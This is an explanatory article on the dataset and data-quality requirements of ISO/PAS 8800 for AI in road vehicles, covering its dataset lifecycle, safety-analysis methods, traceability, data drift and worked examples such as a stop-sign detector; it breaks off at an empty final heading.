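# Dataset and data quality requirements in ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI safety in road vehicles

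## What the specification requires of data, and why

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is a specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. Most of the AI it covers is machine learning. Engineers build such a system by fitting a model to examples, often many thousands of them, rather than by writing rules for recognising a pedestrian or a stop sign. The model's abilities depend heavily on what the examples contain. Clause 11 of the specification is devoted to data and covers how a developer specifies it, looks for gaps in it, checks it and keeps it up to date.

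A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is quicker to produce than a full International Standard. ISO issues one when a market urgently needs agreed guidance, and within six years must either turn it into an International Standard or withdraw it. ISO/PAS 8800 reaches that limit at the end of 2030. The text came from working group 14, "Safety and Artificial Intelligence", part of the subcommittee on electrical and electronic components (SC 32) in ISO's technical committee on road vehicles (TC 22). UL Solutions, which sells training and consulting on the specification, reports in *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that experts from 17 countries took part. Like ISO's standards, the specification is voluntary, though a customer can write it into a contract.

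The 2024 edition is still current, but ISO is working on its replacement. ISO lists it as published and at stage 90.92, "to be revised", and ISO's entry in the Serbian national catalogue dates that stage to 10 February 2026. ISO first planned to revise it as a PAS in two parts but abandoned both projects, the second on 16 March 2026. On 7 October 2026 the subcommittee instead registered two projects for full International Standards: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Part 2 is to apply to any AI technology, with later parts refining it for particular methods such as machine learning, so the detailed data rules may well move into one of those.

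ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. The AI does not have to drive the vehicle; one example in the introduction is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. The specification excludes one-off systems in special vehicles, such as those for drivers with disabilities. For equipment outside the vehicle, such as a system that detects objects and reports them to the vehicle, it covers only the equipment's effect on the vehicle, not how the manufacturer develops it.

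### Faults, insufficiencies and missing data

Two older standards already divide up the ways in which a car's electronics can hurt someone, and ISO/PAS 8800 extends both.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which ISO defines around the malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed memory cell or a programming mistake that stops a brake command from going out. AI runs on ordinary chips and inside ordinary software, so it is exposed to the same faults, and ISO/PAS 8800 keeps and adapts ISO 26262 to address them. UL Solutions says the parts to tailor are those on system development, software and supporting processes. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates how much charge a battery holds, describes the main change to the development cycle. Engineers allocate safety requirements to the AI system as a separate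 unit, and use what they learn there to update the requirements of the system around it.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when a function works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation on the road. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) attributes these hazards to insufficient specification or insufficient performance, and leaves faults to ISO 26262. It applies where a function depends on complex sensors to understand its surroundings. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the concepts of ISO 21448 to AI that does not depend on such sensing. The AI engine controller therefore falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, and the battery study needs only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for the same reason.

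A gap in training data produces a SOTIF hazard. Suppose a pedestrian detector was trained on a dataset with almost no night-time images, and it misses a man crossing an unlit road. An engineer who looks for a fault afterwards will not find one, because the camera delivered a correct image, the processor computed correctly and the code matches its design. The weakness was present from the end of training but showed only in the dark. UL Solutions gives a similar example in which a data specification omits a type of animal, the model never learns it, and the animal's appearance on the road triggers the failure. The diagnosis depends partly on where the gap came from. The specification was insufficient if nobody wrote down that the car would drive at night, but the execution fell short if the specification called for night images and the team collected too few.

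In conventional software, a reviewer can sometimes spot a missing case by reading the requirements or the code. In a learned system, much of that information is elsewhere. According to Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a system's assumptions about the world are in its architecture and training data, and its assumptions about where it will operate are in the test data. They conclude that safety assurance must also cover the data. Writing in November 2024, a month before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, they found that automotive standards reflected this dependence less than general AI standards did.

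### Components rated "quality management"

Developers might hope to exempt many AI components from these requirements on the basis of their ratings under ISO 26262. That standard grades each hazardous event by severity of injury (S0 to S3), exposure, or how likely the situation is to arise (E1 to E4), and controllability, or how well the people involved can avert the harm (C0 to C3, with C3 the worst). Together, these grades determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D. The mildest combinations fall below level A into "quality management" (QM), where a manufacturer's normal quality processes suffice.

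*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2026) argues that an AI component rated QM under ISO 26262 may still need further safety work. The paper's reason is that ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of its first screening, so a hazard with severity and controllability above zero needs a residual risk assessment, however rare the situation. (The paper uses "and" in some places and "or" in others; its own example meets both conditions.) A component can therefore be QM under ISO 26262 and a source of hazards under ISO 21448, and in that case, the paper argues, the developer also needs ISO/PAS 8800.

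Abbaspour and colleagues use the example of a driver-assistance feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. AI-based perception helps to decide whether the car is on one. In the case they analyse, the system mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car then leaves its lane and hits something. They rate this S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which comes out as QM, although one step worse on any of the three scales would have made it level A. The analysis under ISO 21448 gives the same severity and controllability and so calls for a residual risk assessment. They do not carry out that assessment but assume, "for the purposes of this discussion", that the estimated risk exceeds the acceptable limit, and derive further safety requirements from that assumption.

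The case establishes that someone has to do the assessment, but not that the risk is high enough to make further safety requirements on this component necessary. The rating could also be seen as too generous. The paper argues that drivers may not know where the feature is safe to use, and if that is right, C3 seems more apt than C2 and the component is no longer QM. Even then, ISO 26262 would direct engineers towards malfunctions, which do not include a learned confusion between two similar roads.

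The specification supports this principle. According to its introduction, the guidance is relevant wherever a developer can foreseeably allocate safety requirements to the AI, with no minimum integrity level. One requirement that Abbaspour and colleagues derive for their example limits the difference in accuracy between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between dry and wet roads, to 2%. Checking this requires enough data from each type of area and road condition.

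### Seven requirements and four work products

Clause 11, "Data-related considerations", covers pages 62 to 77 of the published text, between the clause on choosing AI technologies and the one on verifying and validating the finished system. Its general requirements take up about a page, and nearly all the rest describes a reference dataset lifecycle.

ISO sells the full 172-page document for 227 Swiss francs. This account relies on the free preview, a summary of the requirements published by the British Standards Institution, and papers by engineers who apply the specification, so it paraphrases the clause. The summary appears in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025) by Hawkins, who teaches at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors SC 32. It lists seven normative requirements, which a developer must meet to claim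 conformity. The night-time example shows what each involves.

1. The developer defines a dataset lifecycle, a set sequence of work, for the datasets used in developing the AI system. A store of images that simply grew as engineers needed them does not qualify.
2. The lifecycle allows for repetition. When an AI safety requirement changes, or cars in service reveal a weakness, the team goes back to the data. A maker that extends a daytime function to night driving has to reopen the dataset.
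3. The lifecycle includes gathering, creation, safety analysis, verification, validation, management and maintenance. Verification checks a dataset against its written requirements, and validation checks that it suits its intended use.
4. The developer identifies the safety properties of the data, qualities such as completeness or independence, and uses them as inputs at different phases. Completeness is the one at stake with night images, and it should affect what the team collects as well as what it later checks.
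5. The developer analyses the data for dataset insufficiencies, the gaps or faults that can lead the AI system to violate an AI safety requirement. Counting too few night images is only the start of this. The team also has to find out why (perhaps the recording cars only went out in office hours) and whether the shortage could make the system miss people it must detect.
6. The developer writes dataset requirements that address those insufficiencies and specify countermeasures. A schedule of night drives would prevent the shortage, and artificially darkened images might mitigate it.
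7. The developer keeps dataset requirements and AI safety requirements traceable to each other, through recorded links.

The last of these is easiest to see in Hawkins's worked example of a stop-sign detector. One safety requirement is that the detector correctly finds stop signs in 95% of the frames with a sign within 80 metres. Together with limits on false detections and position errors, this leads to a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, which combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it places them. The model has to keep that score across conditions that include rain, fog, damaged signs and normal, bright or dark ambient light. A dataset requirement then calls for samples of every viable combination of those conditions. The team can therefore trace the need for pictures of signs in the dark back to the 95% requirement, and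 can see which data a change to that figure would affect.

Developers also have to produce four work products, the documents or other results that serve as evidence: a written dataset lifecycle, evidence of the results of each phase (which could include collection records or the results of label checks), evidence of the safety analyses, and a dataset requirements specification. The list does not name the datasets themselves, so an assessor who follows it will look mainly at records of how the team specified, examined and corrected the data.

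All seven requirements concern process and evidence. None sets a number, such as a minimum count of images, a tolerable rate of wrong labels or a required share of dark scenes. ISO's reason, given in the introduction for the whole document, is that AI applications and their safety requirements vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for an assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that a particular system is safe enough. This approach is hard to fault in a document that covers both engine controllers and pedestrian detectors, because no single dataset size would be meaningful for both. But it leaves every figure to the developer. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) class existing standards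 as high-level guidance and set out to supply measurable requirements of their own.

The figures come from hazard and risk analysis, which ISO places at the level of the whole vehicle, outside the specification. In Hawkins's example, an analysis under ISO 26262 first sets how many missed stop signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles. The 95% figure follows from that limit, the camera's frame rate and the distance the car needs to stop. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this breakdown of vehicle-level limits into specific targets, and that it does not exist for Level 3 automation, where the car drives itself under limited conditions and the driver takes over on request. If this is right, a Level 3 developer could fully meet the traceability requirement by linking every image to a target, even if nobody had justified the target itself.

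## The dataset lifecycle, step by step

Developers may define their own dataset lifecycle or follow the reference lifecycle in Clause 11. In their paper on dataset safety, Abbaspour and colleagues describe the reference lifecycle in six phases: requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance.

The first five form a V, a shape engineers have long used to plan projects. The left arm runs down from requirements to design, implementation is at the bottom, and the right arm runs up from verification to validation. Verification checks the finished dataset against the written requirements, and validation checks it against the purpose behind them. Planning these checks early also improves the requirements. A team that tries to write a test for "sufficient night-time data" soon finds that it needs a measurable threshold, such as "at least 2,000 labelled pedestrians on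 unlit roads".

The table uses the earlier example of the detector that misses people on unlit roads, and gives one way the gap could arise or persist at each phase.

| Phase | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | AI safety requirements, input space | Dataset requirements specification | Nobody writes down that the car will use unlit roads |
| Design | Dataset requirements | Plan for data sources, metadata and labels | The plan has no field for light level |
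| Implementation | The plan | Labelled dataset | A quality filter deletes dark frames |
| Verification | Dataset, written requirements | Pass or fail for each requirement | The check counts pedestrians without separating day from night |
| Validation | Dataset, intended use | Evidence that the data suits that use | The trials take place only on well-lit streets |
| Maintenance | Field data, changed requirements | New version and record of changes | The maker extends the function to night driving but keeps the old data |

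### From requirements to labelled images

Abbaspour and colleagues treat the input space and the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the function is meant to work, as the same thing. Hawkins divides the input space into the conditions on the road, which the ODD describes, and the format and characteristics of the sensor data. The difference matters because photographs of dark streets from a very sensitive camera match the ODD but may show pedestrians more clearly than the car's own camera will. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, the team also used images from a different camera, and justified this on the grounds that the two cameras performed comparably and had the same resolution.

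In the design phase, the team decides where the data will come from. It can record real drives, generate scenes in a simulator, or augment existing images, for instance by darkening them. A simulator can stage a child running into an unlit road without endangering anyone. Augmentation takes little effort, but a darkened daytime photograph still has daytime shadows and no headlight glare, so the team should specify how far such images count towards a requirement for night data. Abbaspour and colleagues treat planning real drives as an optimisation problem, where the aim is to cover the required combinations of conditions in as few kilometres as possible.

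Implementation includes cleaning, labelling and storing the data. Automatic tools do a growing share of the labelling. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a finding that SAM2, a model that outlines objects in images, cuts manual effort by about a third at nearly the same accuracy. They also warn that automatic labelling makes errors that are hard to predict, which slows human review. An average accuracy figure could hide poor results on images taken in the dark. Storage carries a similar risk because lossy compression saves space by discarding detail that people barely see, which may include most of the detail that shows a pedestrian in dark clothes.

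### Dataset safety analysis

In ISO's table of contents, dataset safety analysis, the search for dataset insufficiencies, runs from page 65 to 71, while verification, validation and maintenance get about a page each. Abbaspour and colleagues place this analysis alongside requirements, design and implementation, when a team can still change its plans fairly easily.

Hawkins's summary of the clause's requirements includes no prescribed method for this. The only method named in ISO's table of contents is system-theoretic process analysis, which is the subject of an example in an informative annex. Abbaspour and colleagues chose the four methods below from established safety engineering. Each would reveal something different about the missing pedestrians.

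In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the steps that produce the data and asks what each of a set of guidewords would mean at that step. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts the method to machine learning with guidewords such as "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "incapable", which covers data that nobody can label. Applying "incomplete" to data collection reveals the missing night drives. Applying "incapable" to labelling reveals a less obvious problem, in which the night images exist but the annotator cannot make out the person and draws no box, so the detector learns to treat a dim figure as background. Counting night images would not reveal this. The method is good at finding such possibilities, but it takes a lot of work and does not measure how likely they are.

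Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of causes behind it. Suppose the event is that the dataset lacks night-time pedestrians and nobody notices, which requires both a shortage and a failed check. If the probability of a shortage is 10% and the check misses 10% of shortages, the probability of both is 1%, provided the two failures are independent. But if the requirements never mention night, the recording team schedules no night drives and the verification team does not look for them. That one omission causes both failures, and the true figure could be close to 10%. Drawing the tree can expose this shared cause. Realistic percentages are harder to obtain, since few teams know how often they forget a condition. The method also needs an unwanted event to start from, so a team that has never thought about night driving will not draw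 this tree.

With failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the ways each step could fail, then reasons forwards to the consequences. It usually ranks the failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. This method is the most likely to catch the fault in the quality filter, because filtering has its own row in the worksheet. Someone set the filter's brightness threshold using daytime images, so it now deletes usable night frames as faulty. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that FMEA misses interactions between failures. Suppose the cars record 600 pedestrians at night, the filter removes half, and annotators overlook a third of the rest. Only 200 remain, even though each loss might look tolerable by itself.

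System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines who or what controls a process and what feedback they act on. It can be applied to the making of a dataset. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) does this for a medical model, listing hazards such as a training dataset that is too small, mislabelled or unbalanced. Another is that the data contains clinical features that exist only because physicians already suspected the illness. Road data can have a similar flaw. If cars save a clip only when the current detector reports a pedestrian, the people it misses in the dark never enter the dataset. A manager who sees the number of pedestrians rise on a dashboard might then cancel the night drives. Every component would have worked as intended, so a search for individual failures could easily miss the problem. However, STPA depends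 heavily on the analysts' expertise and can generate more scenarios than a team has time to examine.

### Testing a requirement for 10,000 images

Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate verification with a requirement for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns each pixel to a category such as road or person. The training and validation datasets must contain at least 10,000 annotated images, though the wording doesn't specify whether this minimum applies to each dataset or to both together. The researchers test the requirement with two techniques from software testing. According to Hawkins's summary, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for these techniques when testing AI components, so applying them to datasets is an extension.

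The first technique sorts possible inputs into equivalence classes, groups whose members should all give the same result. Datasets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 annotated images pass, and those of 5,000, 7,500 and 9,000 fail. A dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated also fails. The second technique, boundary-value analysis, tests numbers close to the limit of 10,000, where a programmer may have written "more than" instead of "at least". Datasets of 9,998 and 9,999 annotated images fail, and those of 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002 pass. A dataset of 10,000 images with one left unannotated also fails.

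A real dataset has only one size, so these thirteen cases mainly test the tool that does the counting. This is useful because a tool that counts files instead of annotated images would wrongly include the 1,500 frames that never reached the annotators. But the test checks only the count, not whether 10,000 images are enough for the intended use. A set of 10,000 photographs of sunny motorways would pass, and so would 10,000 consecutive frames from a single drive, which a camera recording 30 frames a second produces in under six minutes.

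That second question belongs to validation. In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Abbaspour and colleagues ask reviewers to ensure that 10,000 is statistically adequate for the ODD, but they list this under verification and give no way to calculate it. Their example of validation concerns shadows that a model might mistake for obstacles, or that might hide a pedestrian. The team creates such scenes in a simulator or with a generative model and adds them to the test dataset. Good results would show that the model copes with simulated shadows, but showing that it copes with real ones takes further work. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* calls for validating the whole process that generates synthetic data and comparing its output with real data. If the model does badly, the root cause may be the data, but the same study notes that it can also lie in the safety requirements or the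 model's design.

Hawkins uses "validated" for checks of datasets against their data requirements, which Abbaspour and colleagues would call verification. One of those checks found too few images with heavy rain, so the team went back to implementation, created synthetic samples with generative AI and inspected a random selection for relevance and accuracy.

### Linking the data to the road

Traceability helps a team decide what such a shortage means. The team can follow the recorded links from the AI safety requirements to the data to find any safety requirement that has no data behind it. It can also follow them from the data back to the requirements to see why it collected a particular kind of image and which safety requirement is affected if those images are scarce. A shortage of heavy-rain images, for example, affects the 95% detection rate for stop signs.

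These links connect one written requirement to another. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes a formal method for connecting the ODD to individual data points. Rabe represents the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines models of how the car and other road users can move with a description of the surroundings, such as the type of road and a minimum light level. The movement models specify where each participant can be, how fast it can go and what paths it can take. Logical constraints remove implausible combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway. A "support function" then assigns to each scenario the data points that show it.

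This makes three properties measurable: whether the data covers the ODD, whether each scenario has a minimum number of examples, and whether the distribution represents the ODD without bias. For example, if the scenario of a car approaching a pedestrian on an unlit road has no examples, the gap is visible however many images the dataset contains. To apply the method, a team describes the ODD in ordinary language, breaks it down into dimensions such as weather and road type, and writes the formal version. It then compares an existing dataset with those dimensions, removes unneeded data and adds what is missing.

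Rabe has designed this method as part of a doctoral project but has yet to show that it works on real datasets. In the abstract, Rabe promises substantially smaller datasets with no loss of performance, but measuring this on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes, three public driving datasets, is among the next steps. Those tests matter because the discarded images might have helped the model in ways that the scenarios do not capture. The method can find gaps only along dimensions that someone has listed. Rabe bases it on objectives from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and writes that current safety standards lack explicit mechanisms for managing datasets. However, the paper does not discuss ISO/PAS 8800, which devotes Clause 11 to such mechanisms. The support function could be one way to meet that standard's traceability requirement.

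### Maintenance after release

A dataset that suits its purpose at release can become unsuitable later. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* points out that training data is valid only for the conditions in which engineers collected it, and calls for monitoring in service to check that the assumptions made during training still hold. A battery's behaviour, for instance, depends on its temperature and age, so a charge estimator trained on new cells may become less accurate as the cells age.

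Engineers call such a change in the inputs data drift. Abbaspour and colleagues list the Kullback–Leibler divergence as one measure of it, D = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)], where p(x) is the share of condition x in the field and q(x) is its share in the training data. If night scenes make up 20% of field images but only 2% of training images, D is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.02) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.98), or about 0.30. If the training data had no night images, D would be infinite. If the shares matched, D would be zero, but this would not show that the detector was safe. For example, night scenes could make up 2% of both datasets while the detector missed half the people in those scenes.

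Other warning signs include a fall in the model's confidence and inputs unlike anything in the training data. A car can monitor all of these while driving because none requires knowing the correct answer. Accuracy can be measured only after someone has labelled a sample of field data.

Much of the work that follows falls under Clause 14 of the specification, on measures during operation. Its subsections cover collecting field data, evaluating the risk, choosing countermeasures, and retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying the AI. In this loop, dataset maintenance turns a weakness found on the road into a new dataset requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues, in their paper on components rated "quality management", say that a modified AI system needs fresh approval before it returns to service. Fresh approval makes sense because retraining can unpredictably change properties the team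 has already verified. A detector that improves at night may get worse by day, so the team has to repeat the old tests as well as run the new ones.

### Two criticisms

In their dataset paper, Abbaspour and colleagues say a primary challenge is for dataset development and safety analysis to keep up with fast-changing driving software without losing rigour. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, found the same tension in interviews with twelve industry professionals and researchers. CI/CD, or continuous integration and continuous delivery, is the practice of continually merging, testing and releasing small software changes. Some interviewees were familiar with ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations largely lacked formal arrangements for conforming to it.

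Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld respond that teams should build conformance into development instead of checking it at the end. Late corrections are especially expensive for AI, because a team may have to collect new data, retrain the model and verify it again, whereas a conventional programmer would rewrite some code. The specification allows this approach because it requires a lifecycle that supports iteration. A team can automatically count images and check metadata with every new version, and can use traceability to limit new analysis to the requirements that a change affects. These measures answer only part of the criticism, because HAZOP and STPA depend on people thinking through what could go wrong. In a second round of six interviews, participants also insisted on keeping humans involved because humans are accountable for the result.

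The other criticism concerns what happens before the dataset lifecycle begins. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the process behind BMW's first Level 3 system, argues that Level 3 developers lack specific targets for the AI component. If that is right, they have nothing firm to derive their dataset requirements from. The problem is smaller up to Level 2, according to the paper, because a supervising driver can correct most errors. A developer there can set a target for the whole vehicle, such as one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, and test it on the road. At Level 3, developers can rely less on the driver to correct errors, and proving safety by road testing alone would take a large fleet many years.

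ISO leaves the underlying hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific documents such as ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving. However, the BMW framework also criticizes ISO 21448, which suggests breaking the vehicle's acceptable risk down into component targets at Level 3 but is vague about how.

The framework's own method is to measure the uncertainty of each component and simulate how errors combine. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively, which gives estimated miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same person is p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃, or about 1.1 in 100,000. An engineer can also use the formula in reverse. Suppose the first sensor is the camera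 and the vehicle is allowed to miss 2 pedestrians in 100,000. The camera could then miss about 2.8 in 1,000, and a dataset requirement can be written to help meet that target. The camera would have to do better if conditions such as heavy rain impaired several sensors at once.

Abbaspour and colleagues suggest another approach in their paper on "quality management" components. The developer sets provisional requirements, uses tests to estimate the remaining risk, and compares it with a vehicle-level target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the developer tightens the requirements and tries again. But their example is a Level 2 feature, which poses little difficulty according to the BMW framework. At Level 3, the developer would still need a way to calculate the vehicle's risk from the component's test results. The BMW framework offers one, though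 the system it supported drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h.

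## Data quality properties, and how much data is enough

A dataset requirement such as "at least 2,000 labelled pedestrians on unlit roads" addresses only how well the data covers dark conditions. The images could still have badly drawn boxes or all come from the same street. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore has developers identify several safety properties of their data. Abbaspour and colleagues take nine properties from the specification but define only completeness and independence. The other seven definitions in the table follow ordinary engineering usage and may differ in detail from ISO's.

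| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Recorded values are close to the true ones | A box sits half a metre to one side of a cyclist |
| Completeness | The data has every required element, including metadata, and covers the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances | The car will drive at night, but the dataset has no night images |
| Correctness | Records state the right thing | An annotator labels a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h |
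| Independence | Datasets do not leak information to each other through shared sources or collection methods | Consecutive video frames go into both training and test data |
| Integrity | Nothing has corrupted the data since its creation | A copying error shifts every label by one frame |
| Representativeness | The mix of conditions matches the ODD | A maker sells the car across Europe but recorded 90% of the images in one sunny city |
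| Temporality | The data is recent enough, and its timestamps agree | The clocks of the camera and laser scanner differ by 0.1 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres |
| Traceability | The origin and purpose of the data are on record | Nobody can tell which annotator labelled a faulty batch |
| Verifiability | Someone can check the data against its requirements | A requirement concerns heavy rain, but the metadata says only "wet" |

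Accuracy and correctness overlap, and "label accuracy" usually means both.

Abbaspour and colleagues also judge how well nine public datasets, simulators and studies address each property. In their view, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset explicitly address correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but address completeness and representativeness only in part. None of the nine explicitly addresses representativeness. Although these are judgements about publications rather than measurements of the data, the pattern is plausible. A team can check for corrupted files using the dataset alone, but judging representativeness requires knowledge of the roads where the car will drive. For example, the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes come from Boston and Singapore, and checking the files will not show how well they represent rural Sweden.

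Hawkins uses a shorter list of four criteria: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The same four appear in AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning that Hawkins and colleagues at York published earlier. Relevance covers much of what the longer list calls representativeness, but the longer list has no direct equivalent of balance, which concerns the number of examples of each class. A shorter list can still conform, because the specification leaves developers to identify the properties that matter for their system. But none of the example's data requirements concerns integrity or temporality, so a developer who copied them would have to deal with corrupted or outdated data elsewhere.

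### One property without another

A representative dataset can easily be incomplete, because it may lack rare cases that are critical to safety. Suppose a team records 10,000 frames at random moments of ordinary driving across the whole ODD, so that each condition appears about as often as it does on the road. If a person lying on an unlit road appears in an average of one frame in 10,000 of such driving, and the frames are independent, the chance that the dataset contains no such frame is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%. The team would need roughly 30,000 frames for a 95% chance of recording at least one.

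The team can stage the scene instead, with a dummy on a closed road. This makes the dataset more complete but less representative, which is usually worth it for training but distorts any average. Say the detector misses 1% of people in ordinary scenes and 50% of those lying in the dark. If staged scenes make up a tenth of the test images, the overall miss rate is 5.9%, compared with about 1% on the road. The road figure is no better as a guide to safety, because it hides a condition in which the detector fails half the time, so the team needs to report the rates for ordinary and staged scenes separately.

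Making labels better can also make a dataset less complete. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example requirement that annotated pedestrians have an occlusion (the share of the body hidden behind something else) of at most 70%. In their test cases, a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden passes and one who is 70.1% hidden fails. This limit makes labelling easier because annotators can barely see the people it excludes. However, a child stepping out between parked cars is mostly hidden at first, when detection would help most. A team that adopts this limit needs another requirement for people who are only just visible, or a reason why the car can wait until they are easier to see.

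The precision is also doubtful. For a pedestrian who would cover 4,000 pixels if fully visible, the difference between 70.0% and 70.1% is four pixels, and annotators have to guess the hidden part of the outline.

### Five data requirements for a traffic-sign detector

Hawkins's worked example shows how a team might turn such properties into requirements. It starts with the target described earlier, detecting stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and with limits on false detections and position errors (here 1.2 metres). These lead to a minimum mean average precision of 0.90 under listed weather, lighting and sign conditions, and five data requirements follow. The team applied these requirements to about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, for a vehicle that will drive in the United Kingdom.

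| Criterion | Data requirement | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images sufficiently represent those from the vehicle's own camera | Compare the two cameras | Comparable performance and identical resolution |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Search for signs that do not apply there | The team removed them |
| Accuracy | Every box contains the entire sign, even if something obscures part of it | Train the annotators and review a random sample | Hawkins reports no error rate |
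| Balance | Each sign in the UK's 2016 traffic-sign regulations has an equal number of samples | Count the classes using metadata | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | Samples represent each viable combination of the listed conditions | Analyse how the conditions are distributed | The team added synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain |

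The example is a simplified illustration, and some of its checks cover only part of the requirement. In a footnote, Hawkins says that images should also reflect the camera's position on the vehicle, but the reported comparison covers only performance and resolution. German traffic keeps to the right, so most signs appear on the opposite side of the image from where they would in Britain. A detector may cope with this difference, but showing that the cameras match does not prove that it will.

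Removing the German signs does not add the British signs that the dataset lacks. The British regulations define hundreds of signs, so 43 German classes cannot provide an equal number of samples for each. Merging the wildlife warnings also departs from the wording of the data requirement. This may be harmless if the car should slow down in the same way for deer and cattle, but it changes what the detector can report. The team should check the merger against the safety requirements and, if it is acceptable, amend the data requirement.

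Balance also conflicts with representativeness, because a balanced dataset has as many examples of a rare warning sign as of a speed limit sign. Hawkins wants this balance in the development data, so that there are enough rare signs for the model to learn from, but not in the final test data.

The requirement on boxes matters because the detector is scored against them. Its position error is measured by intersection over union, which is the area where the detector's box and the annotator's box overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. If a bush hides half of a sign and the annotator draws a box round only the visible half, a detector that correctly infers the whole sign scores only 0.5, and a test with a threshold of 0.75 would count its correct answer as an error. This is presumably why the annotators' training stressed partly obscured signs.

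### Counting the combinations

The completeness requirement refers to six conditions. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high. Glare has four settings, ambient light three, obscuration three (none, 10% or 50%) and damage to the sign three. Together they give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for each type of sign, or 74,304 for all 43 classes, though Hawkins does not calculate these totals. The dataset has only 52,000 images. If the classes were perfectly balanced, each would have about 1,209 images, too few to show the stop sign once in every combination.

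Counting only "viable" combinations reduces the total, but by how much depends on judgement. If the team rules out glare in the dark, 1,296 combinations remain per sign, or 55,728 altogether, which is still too many for the dataset to cover. If it also rules out glare in dense fog, the total falls to 46,440, and the dataset could just cover it, with little more than one image per combination. But the first exclusion is sound only if "glare" means sunlight, because oncoming headlights dazzle cameras at night. Whether the dataset looks large enough can therefore depend on two small decisions about wording, and a developer should record the reason for each.

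Hawkins reports a shortage of images with heavy rain, a single condition. Checking conditions one at a time does not show whether there is enough data, because a dataset can have plenty of images with heavy rain and plenty with badly damaged signs but none with a damaged sign in heavy rain.

Synthetic images make the numbers much easier to reach. The team in the example used generative AI to add glare as well as the rain described earlier, and simple mathematical models to add fog. In principle, software could turn 43 clear photographs, one for each class, into all 74,304 combinations. That dataset would literally meet the requirement but show only 43 physical signs. As with the simulated shadows, good results on it might not carry over to real rain, because the software may leave out drops on the lens or reflections from a wet road.

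Real images can have a similar weakness. A car approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h takes nearly six seconds to cover the last 80 metres, so a camera recording 30 frames a second takes about 170 pictures of that sign. At that rate, 52,000 images could come from about 300 approaches. Abbaspour and colleagues note that dataset specifications can set a minimum number of unique objects, such as traffic lights or signs, and this is a better guide to variety than the number of images.

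One image per combination shows only that the combination is present. To claim with 95% confidence that the detection rate within a single combination is at least 95%, a team would need 59 independent test images without a miss, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. Testing all 1,728 combinations this way would take 101,952 images for stop signs alone. Few teams will collect so many, so most will have to argue that some combinations are similar enough for test results from one to count as evidence for another, and then test the combinations most likely to disprove that argument.

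### How many labels to check

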